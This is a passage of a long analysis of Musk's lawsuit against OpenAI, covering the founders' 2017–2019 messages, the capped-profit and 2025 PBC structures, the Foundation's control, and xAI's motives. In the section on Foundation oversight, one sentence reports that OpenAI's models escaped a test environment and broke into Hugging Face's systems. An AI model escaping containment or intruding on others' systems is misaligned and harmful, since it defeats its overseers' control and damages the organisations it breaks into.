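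Altman sent Musk a draft of OpenAI's charter on April 2 and asked for his thoughts. In the draft, OpenAI made commitments on safety and on sharing the benefits of AGI, but did not commit to remaining a nonprofit. It also said it expected to publish less of its research in future. Musk replied "Sounds fine" within an hour.

On April 23, Zilis gave Musk more detail about the fundraising. OpenAI would sell "equity that has a fixed maximum return" through "a rather unique subsidiary structure", and Altman wanted to close a first round within four to six weeks. She told Musk that he was tentatively due to speak to Altman that Tuesday. Whether or not they spoke, Zilis had sent Musk the outline of what became OpenAI's for-profit company eleven months before the public announcement.

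Zilis worked for Musk and described herself as an "ambiguous advisor" to OpenAI. She offered to spend more hours on "OpenAI oversight" if he wanted. Michigan Public reported that OpenAI's lawyers used messages at the trial that appeared to show she kept Musk informed of OpenAI's decisions after he left. In a CNN article carried in ABC7 News's live updates, Hadas Gold called her role in the flow of information between Musk and OpenAI "fundamental".

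In March 2018, Altman told Microsoft about a plan for "a new commercial venture" in AI training hardware and related services, according to the order on FindLaw. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered "if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans". He couldn't imagine they had funded an open effort so that it could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back". Zilis's emails that spring don't mention the hardware venture, so she may not have known about it. Musk may therefore have known how OpenAI planned to raise money without knowing everything it planned to do with the money.

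### The term sheet

On August 31, 2018, Altman sent Musk a draft term sheet summarizing the main terms of an investment in OpenAI LP, the planned for-profit subsidiary. Musk didn't reply.

When Savitt asked about the document at the trial, Musk answered, "I didn't read the fine print, just the headline", according to The Star's *Musk testifies he did not read 'fine print'* (2026). That report dates the document August 31, 2017, which must be a mistake, because the judge dates it to 2018 and Musk was still negotiating his own for-profit in August 2017.

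The term sheet was apparently only four pages long, and Musk had said several times in his deposition that he didn't think he had read it or looked at it closely, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. Savitt suggested that the two accounts conflicted, but they don't conflict by much, since someone who reads only a headline hasn't looked closely. Musk would still have learned from the headline that a for-profit was on the way, especially after Zilis's emails.

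Savitt then asked Musk to identify any message from 2018 or 2019 in which he had objected. Musk raised his voice and repeated that he was fine with a nonprofit having a capped for-profit arm, which didn't answer the question.

Musk's messages from that December suggest that he didn't consider outside money a betrayal. On December 17, Altman told him about a deal to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft and offered to discuss fundraising in person. Musk replied, "Sounds good". Nine days later he told his co-founders that they needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". He didn't say where the money should come from, and he may still have had Tesla in mind, but he can't have expected donors to provide it.

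### The March 2019 announcement

On March 6, 2019, Altman sent Musk a draft of the announcement OpenAI would publish five days later and asked whether he had anything to add. In a short summary, Altman wrote that OpenAI had created the "capped-profit company", raised a first round of funding, and made clear to all investors that "they should never expect a profit". He also wanted Musk's advice on a "multi-billion dollar investment" that OpenAI was discussing.

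Musk's lawyers objected, with some justification, to the line about never expecting a profit, which reads as though the investors were practically making a donation. In the draft below it, OpenAI explained that first-round investors could earn up to 100 times their money. Altman was probably repeating a standard warning that investors might lose everything, but a busy person who read only the summary would have misunderstood the terms.

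Gonzalez Rogers wrote in January 2026 that no evidence suggested Altman had shared "the specifics" of the profit cap with Musk, or told him that OpenAI had transferred "substantially all" its assets out of the nonprofit. But the draft in the email archives gave the 100-fold limit for the first round and said that the new company already employed most of OpenAI's staff, so the finding is narrower than it sounds. Musk apparently didn't learn the total that investors could receive before the nonprofit got the rest, which OpenAI's own witness put at "north of $250 billion", or that nearly all the nonprofit's intellectual property had moved too.

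Despite those large omissions, it's hard to see how Musk could have read the draft and thought the for-profit was a minor addition. OpenAI wrote that the name "OpenAI" would from then on refer to the new company, which would need "many billions of dollars". Musk told jurors that a for-profit arm was acceptable if it didn't become "the main thing", and by that test he had grounds to object in March 2019.

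Musk didn't reply to the draft. On March 11, he forwarded Altman a Bloomberg story headlined "AI Research Group Co-Founded by Elon Musk Starts For-Profit Arm". He asked Altman to "be explicit" that Musk had no financial interest in the new company. Altman replied "on it" seven minutes later.

OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk was protecting his own interests "without crying 'fraud' for years". He may instead have wanted the public to know that he wasn't making money from a charity he had funded. Either way, he knew the for-profit existed, and his published messages from the time contain no complaint about it.

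### "Captured by Microsoft"

Musk's first public complaint in these records came eighteen months later and was about openness. On September 22, 2020, OpenAI announced that it had given Microsoft an exclusive license to its language model GPT-3. Two days later, Musk replied to critics on Twitter that "This does seem like the opposite of open" and that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

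At the trial, Microsoft's lawyer, Russell Cohen, got Musk to agree that he had described himself as "literal" and as someone who "said what he meant", then confronted him with the post. Musk answered that he had meant it at the time, but that Altman had then reassured him that OpenAI was still following its mission and free to release its technology, Piedmont Exedra reported.

This may be true. The email archives, compiled before the trial, contain no messages between the two men from March 2019 to October 2022, but Altman could have reassured him by phone. Even by Musk's account, though, Altman was responding to a concern about Microsoft's influence and said nothing to suggest that the for-profit arm no longer existed.

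Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that Musk never contacted him to say Microsoft's investments broke any special terms or commitments, according to Quartz (2026). But Microsoft knew Musk was unhappy. In notes from an October 2020 executives' meeting, Nadella commented that the company needed to think through Musk's perspective on "closed openai".

### When Musk became suspicious

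Musk has given several dates for when he stopped trusting his co-founders. In his deposition, he said he "started to suspect that he was being swindled" in 2017, and that their real goal might be a "closed-source maximum-profit entity". He told jurors much the same about 2017, according to Bloomberg. Before the trial, his lawyers argued that he couldn't have discovered the full extent of the fraud until 2023, when OpenAI announced a $10 billion deal with Microsoft.

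At the trial, Musk reconciled these dates by describing three phases. According to Ortutay, he said he was enthusiastic at first, then lost confidence, and in late 2022 thought, "wait a second, these guys are betraying their promise". His lawyer Molo also placed the break in 2022, telling jurors that the new Microsoft deal was "a horse of a completely different color" from the earlier capped investments.

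It's reasonable to distinguish suspicion from knowledge, and a company can change so gradually that nobody notices when it happens. But a donor who suspected a swindle in 2017 would be expected to read a four-page term sheet in 2018, or to ask what had moved into the new company in 2019. It's more likely that Musk had stopped paying close attention because he thought OpenAI was going to fail.

Musk's message to Altman on October 23, 2022, fits that explanation. He wrote that he "was disturbed to see OpenAI with a $20B valuation". He said he had provided almost all the seed money and most of the early rounds, and called the situation "a bait and switch". The valuation had prompted him to write, and he described his charitable gifts in the language of startup investment.

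Altman forwarded the message to Zilis, by then on OpenAI's board, and asked for advice. She couldn't tell whether Musk was upset about having no stock, about OpenAI still using the name he had funded, or about its direction. She and Altman both recalled that Musk had turned down an offer of equity, though each seemed to think the other had made it. Altman wrote back to Musk that evening, "I agree this feels bad". He offered equity again and said they had seen "no alternative to a structure change" given how much capital they needed.

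## Is OpenAI's structure today the one Musk agreed to?

OpenAI's structure today matches the one Musk agreed to only in outline. In September 2017, Musk agreed that OpenAI should create a for-profit company and keep the nonprofit "in some form". OpenAI now consists of a for-profit company and a nonprofit, and in the post it calls this "the exact structure" he agreed to. But the founders never settled what the nonprofit would do, and in the messages published so far, nobody suggested giving it control of the company, which is its most important power today.

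OpenAI also had a different structure in between, from 2019 to 2025. The three compare as follows:

| | The 2017 idea | OpenAI LP (2019) | OpenAI Group PBC (October 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the company | A board on which Musk would choose four of the first seven directors | The nonprofit's board | A board that the nonprofit appoints |
| Who owns it | Musk would have a majority at first, and co-founders and investors the rest | Investors and employees, up to a cap; the nonprofit owns all returns above it | The nonprofit about 26%, Microsoft about 27%, employees and other investors 47% |
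| Limits on profit | None in the published messages | 100 times the investment for the first investors, less for later ones | None |
| Where staff and technology sit | Unsettled, but the company would take the OpenAI name | Almost entirely in the company | In the company, with a right of access for the nonprofit |

The 2017 column describes proposals. The founders never signed anything.

### What the 2017 plan left out

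Under Musk's proposal, shareholders would have chosen the first directors. The nonprofit would therefore have had a vote only if it owned shares, and nobody mentioned giving it any.

Sutskever wanted a company "beholden to the mission", but the only way anyone on the call suggested to achieve this was the B-corp form, which is fairly weak by itself. By default, the directors of a Delaware PBC balance the mission against shareholders' interests. If they grossly disregard the mission, only shareholders have recourse, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee. Musk would have held most of the shares, so he would have been best placed to enforce the mission.

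### The capped-profit company

OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, a business in which a general partner makes the decisions and limited partners share the profits. The nonprofit was the general partner, and investors and employees were the limited partners. Each limited partner agreed in advance to a cap on their returns. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could eventually collect at most $1 billion. Anything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. When OpenAI (2019) announced the company that March, it said it expected to set lower caps in later rounds.

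The rules on control mattered at least as much as the caps, which got most of the attention. Investors and employees signed agreements that the company's duty to OpenAI's charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the company, and those who did couldn't vote on decisions where the investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts.

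Musk's lawyers called the cap "illusory". The caps did add up to more than $250 billion, and few companies in the world were worth that much in 2019. But by October 2025, when OpenAI removed the caps, it was worth about $500 billion, and it no longer seemed far-fetched that the nonprofit would receive returns above them.

For a donor to the nonprofit, the move of staff and technology was probably a bigger change than the cap. The nonprofit transferred all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property to the company, according to the order on FindLaw, and kept some educational programs and policy work. Its influence over the technology now depended on its rights over the company.

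### Microsoft's investments

Microsoft made three large investments under the capped structure, and the judge sets out the limit on each:

- $1 billion in July 2019, with a right to profits of up to $20 billion
- $2 billion in March 2021, with a limit of $12 billion
- $10 billion in January 2023, with a limit of $60 billion

The multiple fell from 20 to 6, as OpenAI had predicted. But the $60 billion limit would rise by 20% a year from January 2025, doubling in about four years. A cap that grows this quickly would benefit the nonprofit much less than a fixed one. Microsoft invested another $750 million in late 2024.

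The 2019 deal also gave Microsoft rights that the caps didn't limit. Microsoft became the exclusive cloud supplier to the company and the nonprofit. It also got an exclusive license to commercialize one OpenAI model for a year, during which OpenAI couldn't open-source it. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that Microsoft had a "significant but not majority" stake and could take a seat on the nonprofit's board, though it hadn't yet done so.

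### The plan to end nonprofit control

In February 2022, Altman told Microsoft about plans for a new structure. One aim was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk". The risk was probably a tax problem, since US charities may not operate for the benefit of private individuals.

The nonprofit's control was tested most seriously in November 2023, when its board fired Altman, saying it had lost confidence in his candor. He returned within five days, after pressure from Microsoft and the staff, and most of the directors who had fired him left. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, by the law scholars Murray and Andhov (2026), concludes that the mechanism for keeping OpenAI accountable "was the one that lost".

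In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a public benefit corporation that would run the whole business. The nonprofit would have its own staff and do charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science, but it would no longer control the company. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that nonprofit control over how AGI is developed was so important to the mission that removing it would violate OpenAI's duty to the public.

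OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered (OpenAI, 2025). The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change directly to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general.

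OpenAI still abandoned the caps. Altman told employees that the caps had made sense when it seemed there might be "one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world with many strong AI companies. This reason isn't very convincing. If competition made enormous profits unlikely, investors would rarely have reached their caps, so keeping them would have cost little. Ordinary shares are simpler, though, and easier to sell to investors.

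### The October 2025 restructuring

OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the stakes at closing as 26% for the OpenAI Foundation, roughly 27% for Microsoft and 47% for current and former employees and other investors. The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

Without caps, shareholders can gain much more. Microsoft's shares were worth about $135 billion at closing, whereas the caps on returns from its three large investments totaled $92 billion before the annual increases. Fortune (2025) reported that, in a separate agreement, Microsoft gave up its position as exclusive cloud supplier and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

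The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N, rather than through its 26% stake. These shares give it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and the power to remove them at any time. Other shareholders can also remove directors, but only by a two-thirds vote and no more than a third of the board in any year, according to Not For Private Gain. At closing, if the Foundation had voted against removal, the other shareholders would have needed about 90% of their own shares to reach two-thirds.

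The attorneys general supervise charities, and both agreed not to object to the restructuring only after OpenAI accepted a list of conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) has the fuller text, and Delaware's terms are mostly the same. The main ones are:

- The PBC has the same mission as the Foundation and can't change it without the Foundation's written approval.
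- On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, and not the shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the PBC's board, and within a year a second Foundation director must also serve only the Foundation.
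- The PBC must give the Foundation reasonable access to its research, models and staff free of charge.
- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or the loss of its right to appoint directors.

The last condition gives California a warning but no veto power. The memorandum also lets the Foundation's board decide when, "if ever", to give up its Class N shares. So the directors can give up the Foundation's control whenever they choose, unless an attorney general goes to court to stop them.

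### Is the Foundation's stake worth $130 billion?

The Foundation's 26% stake was worth $130 billion in October 2025. That implies a value of $500 billion for the whole company, which fits the terms of the restructuring. By the time OpenAI published the post in January, the figure was a little low. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the New York Times, which obtained a tax filing that values the Foundation's shares at about $140.2 billion on December 31, 2025, and its rights to further shares at $26.8 billion, for a total of $167 billion. OpenAI may not have finished those accounts when it wrote the post.

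Since then, the Foundation's stake has fallen as a percentage but risen in value. When OpenAI sells new shares, existing owners hold a smaller percentage of a company with more money. In March 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain (2026) calculated that if all of that money bought new shares, the Foundation's stake fell to 22.3%, worth about $190 billion.

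In November, OpenAI reportedly raised another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, with up to $9 billion more to come (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). The same calculation gives a stake of roughly 22%, worth about $275 billion without the warrant. This is only an estimate, because OpenAI's page on its structure still gives the percentage at closing and the company may have issued other shares, for example to employees.

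Little of this wealth is cash. The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and gave away about $41 million that year. The Chronicle of Philanthropy notes that much of the original $130 billion existed only on paper.

It is also hard to say whether the nonprofit got a fair price for what it gave up. Under the old structure, it reportedly held about 2% of the company, plus the right to all profits above the caps. Now it has a much larger share but no special claim if profits become enormous. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many shares the warrant could bring, so outsiders can't properly compare the old and new arrangements.

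### Does the Foundation really control the company?

OpenAI says that the nonprofit still controls the company and that its stake makes it more useful than before. Taylor (2025), writing as chair of the board in *Built to benefit everyone*, says the nonprofit "remains in control" and now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". He announced that it would start with a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and protecting society from the risks of AI. The nonprofit will have more to give as the company grows.

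The part about money is persuasive. Under the capped structure, the nonprofit might have waited many years for the company's profits to exceed the caps. Even Not For Private Gain, which describes the restructuring as a major loss for the public, counts the Foundation's ability to start spending sooner as a benefit. So far the Foundation has been slow to spend. It set no deadline for the $25 billion, and in March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, less than 1% of its estimated wealth.

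The argument about control is weaker. Murray and Andhov write that the Foundation controls the company "in form", but that in practice OpenAI is "a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder". Much of the criticism is about who sits on the boards. By September 2026, the Foundation had ten directors, and all except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. If the PBC's board put investors first, the Foundation would have to replace that board's directors, so nine of the Foundation's ten directors would be voting on whether to dismiss themselves. OpenAI hadn't yet named the second independent director, and the deadline was about a month away.

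Orson Aguilar, a leader of the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, asked whether the Foundation was "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes the Foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman. Another critic, Weissman, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company.

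Weissman overstated the case. The nonprofit's board fired Altman in 2023, although it couldn't keep him out. Kolter testified at the trial that his committee formally requested delays to model releases twice, and caused other delays by asking for more information. He said he met no resistance. A body with purely nominal powers wouldn't have delayed anything, but these delays don't show what would happen if the committee tried to stop a product the company badly needed.

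Other evidence also suggests that the Foundation's oversight is weak. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation had a chief executive or any staff to oversee the company. Taylor testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", which is hard to reconcile with what the attorneys general had negotiated. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the investigation, but hasn't said whether the committee knew about earlier warning signs.

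The critics' comparison with the 2019 structure is stronger than their claim that the nonprofit's control is an illusion. The nonprofit used to manage the company, and the mission came first in every decision. Now the nonprofit appoints the company's board, and the mission must come first only on safety and security. On other matters, such as lobbying or prices, the directors may weigh the mission against the shareholders' interests. OpenAI had also committed to reserving AGI for the nonprofit to govern, and Not For Private Gain calls the loss of that commitment "poignant". It also raises the concern that the warrant will reward the Foundation for speed when caution might serve the public better.

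### What "exact" gets right and wrong

Some features of today's structure match the 2017 plan, including a few that OpenAI LP lacked. The company is a PBC, like the one Musk wanted and then registered. It has the OpenAI name, its investors' profits are uncapped, and the nonprofit still exists. These similarities are enough to support OpenAI's complaint that Musk sued to undo a kind of arrangement he had once favored.

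But "exact" is wrong about ownership and control, the issues the founders argued about. Musk would have begun with a majority of the shares and the power to choose most of the board, and he has neither today. Immediately after making its claim, OpenAI quotes his remark that the nonprofit should exist "in some form." That remark is too vague to describe an exact structure, because it would fit a powerful parent organization just as well as a small charity.

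The differences don't all help Musk. Even on the critics' account, the Foundation has more power over OpenAI than anyone proposed to give the nonprofit in September 2017. The closest match to the 2017 idea is the plan OpenAI announced in December 2024, in which a PBC would run the business beside a separate charity. OpenAI abandoned that plan five months later, after pressure from the attorneys general, and its structure is now less like the one it says Musk agreed to.

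## Is the lawsuit a campaign to help Musk's own AI company?

Musk was running a competitor, xAI, when he sued OpenAI, and some of what he asked the court to do would have helped xAI a great deal. OpenAI is probably right that this was one of his motives. But he had complained about OpenAI before he founded xAI, people who didn't own a rival company made similar complaints, and his main claims were strong enough to reach a jury. OpenAI hasn't shown that the case was little more than an attempt to do harm, which is what "harassment" implies.

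### Which four attempts?

In the January 2026 post, OpenAI calls the "latest variant of this lawsuit" Musk's fourth attempt at "these particular claims". It had used the same number in December 2024, when OpenAI described his latest filing as his "fourth attempt in less than a year to reframe his claims". Musk filed another complaint between the two posts, so the counts can't cover the same documents. OpenAI doesn't list the four attempts in either post. The most likely counts are:

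| Musk's filing | December 2024 count | January 2026 count |
|---|---|---|
| State complaint, February 2024 | 1 | 1 |
| Federal complaint, August 2024 | 2 | 2 |
| Amended federal complaint, November 2024 | 3 | 3 |
| Motion to block the restructuring, November 2024 | 4 | not counted |
| Second amended complaint, May 2025 | not yet filed | 4 |

In the state suit, Musk argued that OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, a 2015 email exchange with Altman and a blog post together formed a contract he called the "Founding Agreement". He said it required OpenAI to open-source its latest technology and not to license it to Microsoft. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, and the court set a hearing for June 12, 2024. According to OpenAI's later counterclaims, Musk's lawyers told OpenAI on the morning of June 11 that he was withdrawing the suit, and gave no reason. CryptoSlate's *Elon Musk drops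 lawsuit against OpenAI* notes that he withdrew it without prejudice, so he was free to sue again.

Musk sued again in August 2024, in federal court and with new lawyers. Toberoff called the abandoned suit a "Goldfish" and the new one a "Great White". By the end of November, the case had 26 claims, including antitrust and racketeering. Microsoft had become a defendant, and Zilis and xAI had joined Musk as plaintiffs. Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring in March 2025 and dismissed some of the claims on May 1. Musk tried to revive several of them in his second amended complaint. That August, she dismissed three for good, including two for racketeering, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025).

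There were two lawsuits, and OpenAI counts four by including revisions of the second. Plaintiffs often amend complaints. The claims differed somewhat, since the first suit relied mainly on a contract and the jury in 2026 considered a charitable trust and unjust enrichment, but the underlying story hardly changed.

Musk's handling of his cases gives OpenAI a better complaint than the number does. He dropped one case the day before he would have had to defend it, then filed a bigger one two months later. He also gave up his fraud claims just before the trial, which left two of the 26 claims to be tried against OpenAI, as Fortune (2026) reported. Some of the other claims had failed, but the judge had only postponed the antitrust claims.

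### xAI and the timing of the suit

In its counterclaims, OpenAI dates Musk's campaign to March 2023, when he incorporated xAI in Nevada. He didn't announce the company until July 12. Days after incorporating it, he publicly supported a six-month pause on developing AI more advanced than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. A few weeks later, his lawyer asked OpenAI for confidential internal documents, saying that Musk, as a former donor and director, wanted to be sure Microsoft wasn't taking advantage of OpenAI.

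Musk's request for OpenAI's private files looks worse than his call for a pause, because someone who makes such a request should disclose that he is setting up a competitor. Many researchers with no stake in xAI also wanted a pause, and Musk had worried about AI since before he helped found OpenAI.

The lawsuit could also have helped xAI by disrupting OpenAI's funding. OpenAI said in April 2025 that investors in its recent funding rounds could withhold or reclaim some of their money if it failed to simplify its structure. An order blocking the restructuring could therefore have cost OpenAI money it was counting on, while xAI, by then valued at $80 billion, continued to raise its own. xAI was a plaintiff when Musk asked for that order, so it's hard to argue that the company had nothing to do with the case.

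If Musk meant to slow OpenAI down, he had limited success. OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025 and raised $122 billion in March 2026, a month before the trial. Investors may have demanded better terms because of the lawsuit, but nobody outside the negotiations can tell.

In March 2024, less than two weeks after Musk's first suit, OpenAI's lawyers portrayed him as a former backer who wanted his startup to profit from someone else's work, according to Fortune (2024). They made this argument about his motive before the takeover bid and before xAI filed its own suit against OpenAI.

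But xAI can't explain the complaints Musk made before it existed. He criticized OpenAI's closeness to Microsoft in 2020, and he sent Altman his "bait and switch" message five months before he incorporated xAI. He wasn't a neutral observer in those years, though, because he had left OpenAI to pursue AGI at Tesla.

The timing of the lawsuit fits either side's story. OpenAI says Musk couldn't bear the success of ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. Musk says he realized he had been betrayed around the time of Microsoft's $10 billion investment, which OpenAI announced two months later.

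### The $97.4 billion bid

On February 10, 2025, six days after the judge heard arguments on blocking the restructuring, Musk's lawyer sent OpenAI's board an offer of $97.375 billion for the nonprofit's assets. The bidders were xAI and a group of investors, many of them already backers of Musk's other companies. The board unanimously rejected it on February 14. (In its counterclaims, OpenAI misdates the rejection to 2024.)

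OpenAI calls the bid a sham, and has some good evidence. Musk's lawyer gave the bid letter to The Wall Street Journal before it reached the board. The letter included no proof that the bidders had the money, and none of them had examined the business. One investor, Ron Baron, said on CNBC that he had committed $5 million, about 0.005% of the price. According to OpenAI, he also suggested the point was to get "discovery" and see "behind the wall" at the company.

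OpenAI's claim that the price was a joke is less persuasive. It says the figure refers to 974 Praf, a character in a science fiction novel by Iain Banks. But Musk's 2022 offer for Twitter, $54.20 a share, was widely read as a joke about cannabis, and he still bought the company.

A rival bid can also be a legitimate way to stop a charity from selling too cheaply, and OpenAI was planning to have the nonprofit exchange its interest in the business for shares. Musk's lawyers said within days that he would withdraw the bid if OpenAI gave up its plan, so he may have mainly wanted to obstruct the restructuring. Either a worried donor or a competitor could have had that aim.

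A worried donor, however, would be less likely to bid for the assets alongside his own AI company. Musk was arguing in court that OpenAI's technology belonged in a charity, but his bid would have transferred the charity's assets to a group of for-profit investors. The nonprofit would have received a lot of cash to spend on other things, but it did better by refusing. Eight months later it had a stake worth $130 billion and had kept formal control, although OpenAI's value had risen in the meantime.

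The bid nearly became a bigger issue at the trial on April 30, 2026, when Musk's lawyers failed to object to a document during his cross-examination, which opened the door to damaging evidence about the bid. Atkins (2026) reported in *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid* that the judge paused the trial to deal with the problem.

### OpenAI's counterclaims

OpenAI countersued Musk and xAI on April 9, 2025. It asked the court to stop Musk from taking "further unlawful and unfair action" and to hold him responsible for the harm already done. It complained about the bid, the lawsuits, his posts on X calling OpenAI "evil" and "a total scam", and letters urging the attorneys general of California and Delaware to force an auction of the nonprofit's assets.

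Musk asked Gonzalez Rogers to dismiss the counterclaims, and she refused on August 12. BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported that he would have to face claims of a "years-long harassment campaign". The ruling was a limited win for OpenAI, because at that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal wrong.

The counterclaims weren't part of the 2026 trial. They were still unresolved when it ended in May, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*, and no ruling on them appears to have followed. When OpenAI wrote about "harassment" in January 2026, it was repeating an accusation it had not yet proved.

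### The trade-secrets suit

xAI sued OpenAI separately in September 2025, alleging that OpenAI had poached its staff and encouraged them to bring confidential information with them, including source code. In its answer, OpenAI said xAI was trying to "bully and threaten" employees who had left, and to distract from Musk's own failures in AI.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade secrets suit against OpenAI in February 2026 and again on June 15, the second time without letting xAI revise its complaint. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) explains that she found that asking a new hire to talk about past work isn't the same as encouraging theft. xAI had also failed to show that OpenAI induced one of its former engineers, Xuechen Li, to steal secrets, according to the South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret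 lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

xAI, now part of SpaceX, appealed in July (MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)). OpenAI has asked for $1 million in legal fees. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*, points out that it did so days after Apple had filed a trade-secrets suit of its own against OpenAI.

The two dismissals are good evidence that xAI had weak grounds for suing. They are weaker evidence about Musk's case over the nonprofit, which involved different facts and a different judge. Technology companies often sue when staff leave for a competitor, and the Apple suit shows that Musk's company wasn't the only one to accuse OpenAI.

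Musk is also suing OpenAI and Apple in Texas, and in July he won an order that could revive the postponed antitrust claims in California. Swift and Wilts (2026), in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, write that he is "hardly a stranger" to using the legal system to benefit his AI ambitions. They also doubt that the California claims will get far. Gonzalez Rogers said after the trial that there is "a lot of competition in this particular industry" (Swift, 2026).

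### What Musk asked for

On January 16, 2026, the day OpenAI published its post, Musk told the court that if he won, he wanted disgorgement of between about $79 billion and $134 billion, including Microsoft's gains. Disgorgement is an order that makes a defendant hand over what it gained by wrongdoing, even if the plaintiff lost much less.

The figures came from Paul Wazzan, an expert witness for Musk. To work out OpenAI's part, he multiplied the current value of the for-profit company by the nonprofit's share, and then by the portion of the nonprofit's value that he attributed to Musk.

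Wazzan's estimate depends almost entirely on that last step. Musk gave $38 million, about 28.5% of the nonprofit's donations from 2016 to 2020, and 28.5% of a $130 billion stake is about $37 billion. Even Wazzan's lowest total is more than twice that. Microsoft's part explains some of the difference, but Wazzan presumably also credited Musk for things other than money, such as his reputation and his help with recruiting. Any percentage assigned to those would be very hard to defend.

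Musk was asking for between 2,000 and 3,500 times what he had donated. Donors normally get nothing back, and OpenAI's first investors, who had bought a right to profits, originally had their returns capped at 100 times their investment.

The source of the money was more embarrassing for Musk. OpenAI's (2026) response to his later request quotes Wazzan's deposition, where he said that "all of it", meaning the gain he had calculated for OpenAI, was a gain by the nonprofit. He agreed that some of the nonprofit's interest would pass to Musk. Musk, who had accused others of stealing a charity, was therefore asking for a large part of its wealth, and might have become a major owner of his main competitor.

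On April 7, three weeks before the trial, Musk changed his request and asked for all the gains, including Microsoft's, to go to the nonprofit. Toberoff told The Wall Street Journal that Musk was "not seeking a single dollar for himself" and that this had been the essence of the case from the start. That is hard to reconcile with the January filing, but it had some basis, because three of the original 26 claims did seek money for the nonprofit. Gonzalez Rogers had dismissed those claims, ruling that Musk had no standing to sue on its behalf.

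OpenAI called the change an ambush. It said Musk's lawyers had confirmed to the judge as late as March 13 that they sought the same remedy on all four claims then remaining, and that Wazzan hadn't calculated any gains by Altman, Brockman or the for-profit company. It also argued that the new request was an attempt to bring back the claims the judge had dismissed.

The change answers the charge that Musk was suing to get richer, but it doesn't rule out a competitor's motive. He also asked the court to:

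- remove Altman from the nonprofit's board, and Altman and Brockman from their jobs;
- undo the October 2025 restructuring;
- hold OpenAI to its original commitments, with continuing power over "any future product release, capital raise, or corporate transaction".

These could be reasonable remedies for a charity whose leaders had betrayed it. They would also have removed the chief executive of xAI's rival and put the rival's products under a federal judge's supervision. Musk called undoing the 2025 transaction the most fundamental part of his request, which is odd because his own expert on nonprofits, David Schizer, had testified that he was concerned about earlier restructurings, not the transaction itself.

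### Critics who didn't own a rival

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to submit an amicus brief, a document in which outsiders give a court their views. Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig filed the request for them. They argued that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit roots. One called Altman "a person of low integrity" and accused him of lying to staff about his role in agreements that barred departing employees from ever criticizing the company.

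The former employees' brief is some of the best evidence that a person could object to OpenAI's plans without being a competitor. Even if they held a grudge against Altman, that wouldn't give them a reason to want xAI to win. The brief offers little evidence about whether anyone made a promise to Musk.

California's attorney general declined to join Musk's lawsuit that same month, but he and Delaware's attorney general pressed OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in control. They evidently thought there was a problem worth fixing and that they could fix it without Musk.

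### A rival can have a case

Whether OpenAI wronged Musk doesn't depend on whether he wanted to hurt a competitor. Companies can bring sound lawsuits against competitors for selfish reasons. Local News Matters reported that Gonzalez Rogers put Musk's charity claims ahead of the rest because of their importance to the public. She later found enough evidence for a jury to hear them.

Musk's motive matters to parts of the case. His account of spoken assurances depends on his word, and jurors could reasonably trust him less because he owned xAI. His ownership of xAI was also a good reason to be careful about the remedies, especially any that would let him take a share of OpenAI or weaken its management. But his motive has no bearing on what Altman and Brockman told him in 2017, years before xAI existed.

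OpenAI's lawyer Savitt told jurors in his opening statement, "It's too late now to gin up something to harm a competitor," as quoted in Time (2026). The jurors agreed that Musk had sued too late, and the verdict didn't require them to decide why he had sued.

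## What did the court decide about these events?

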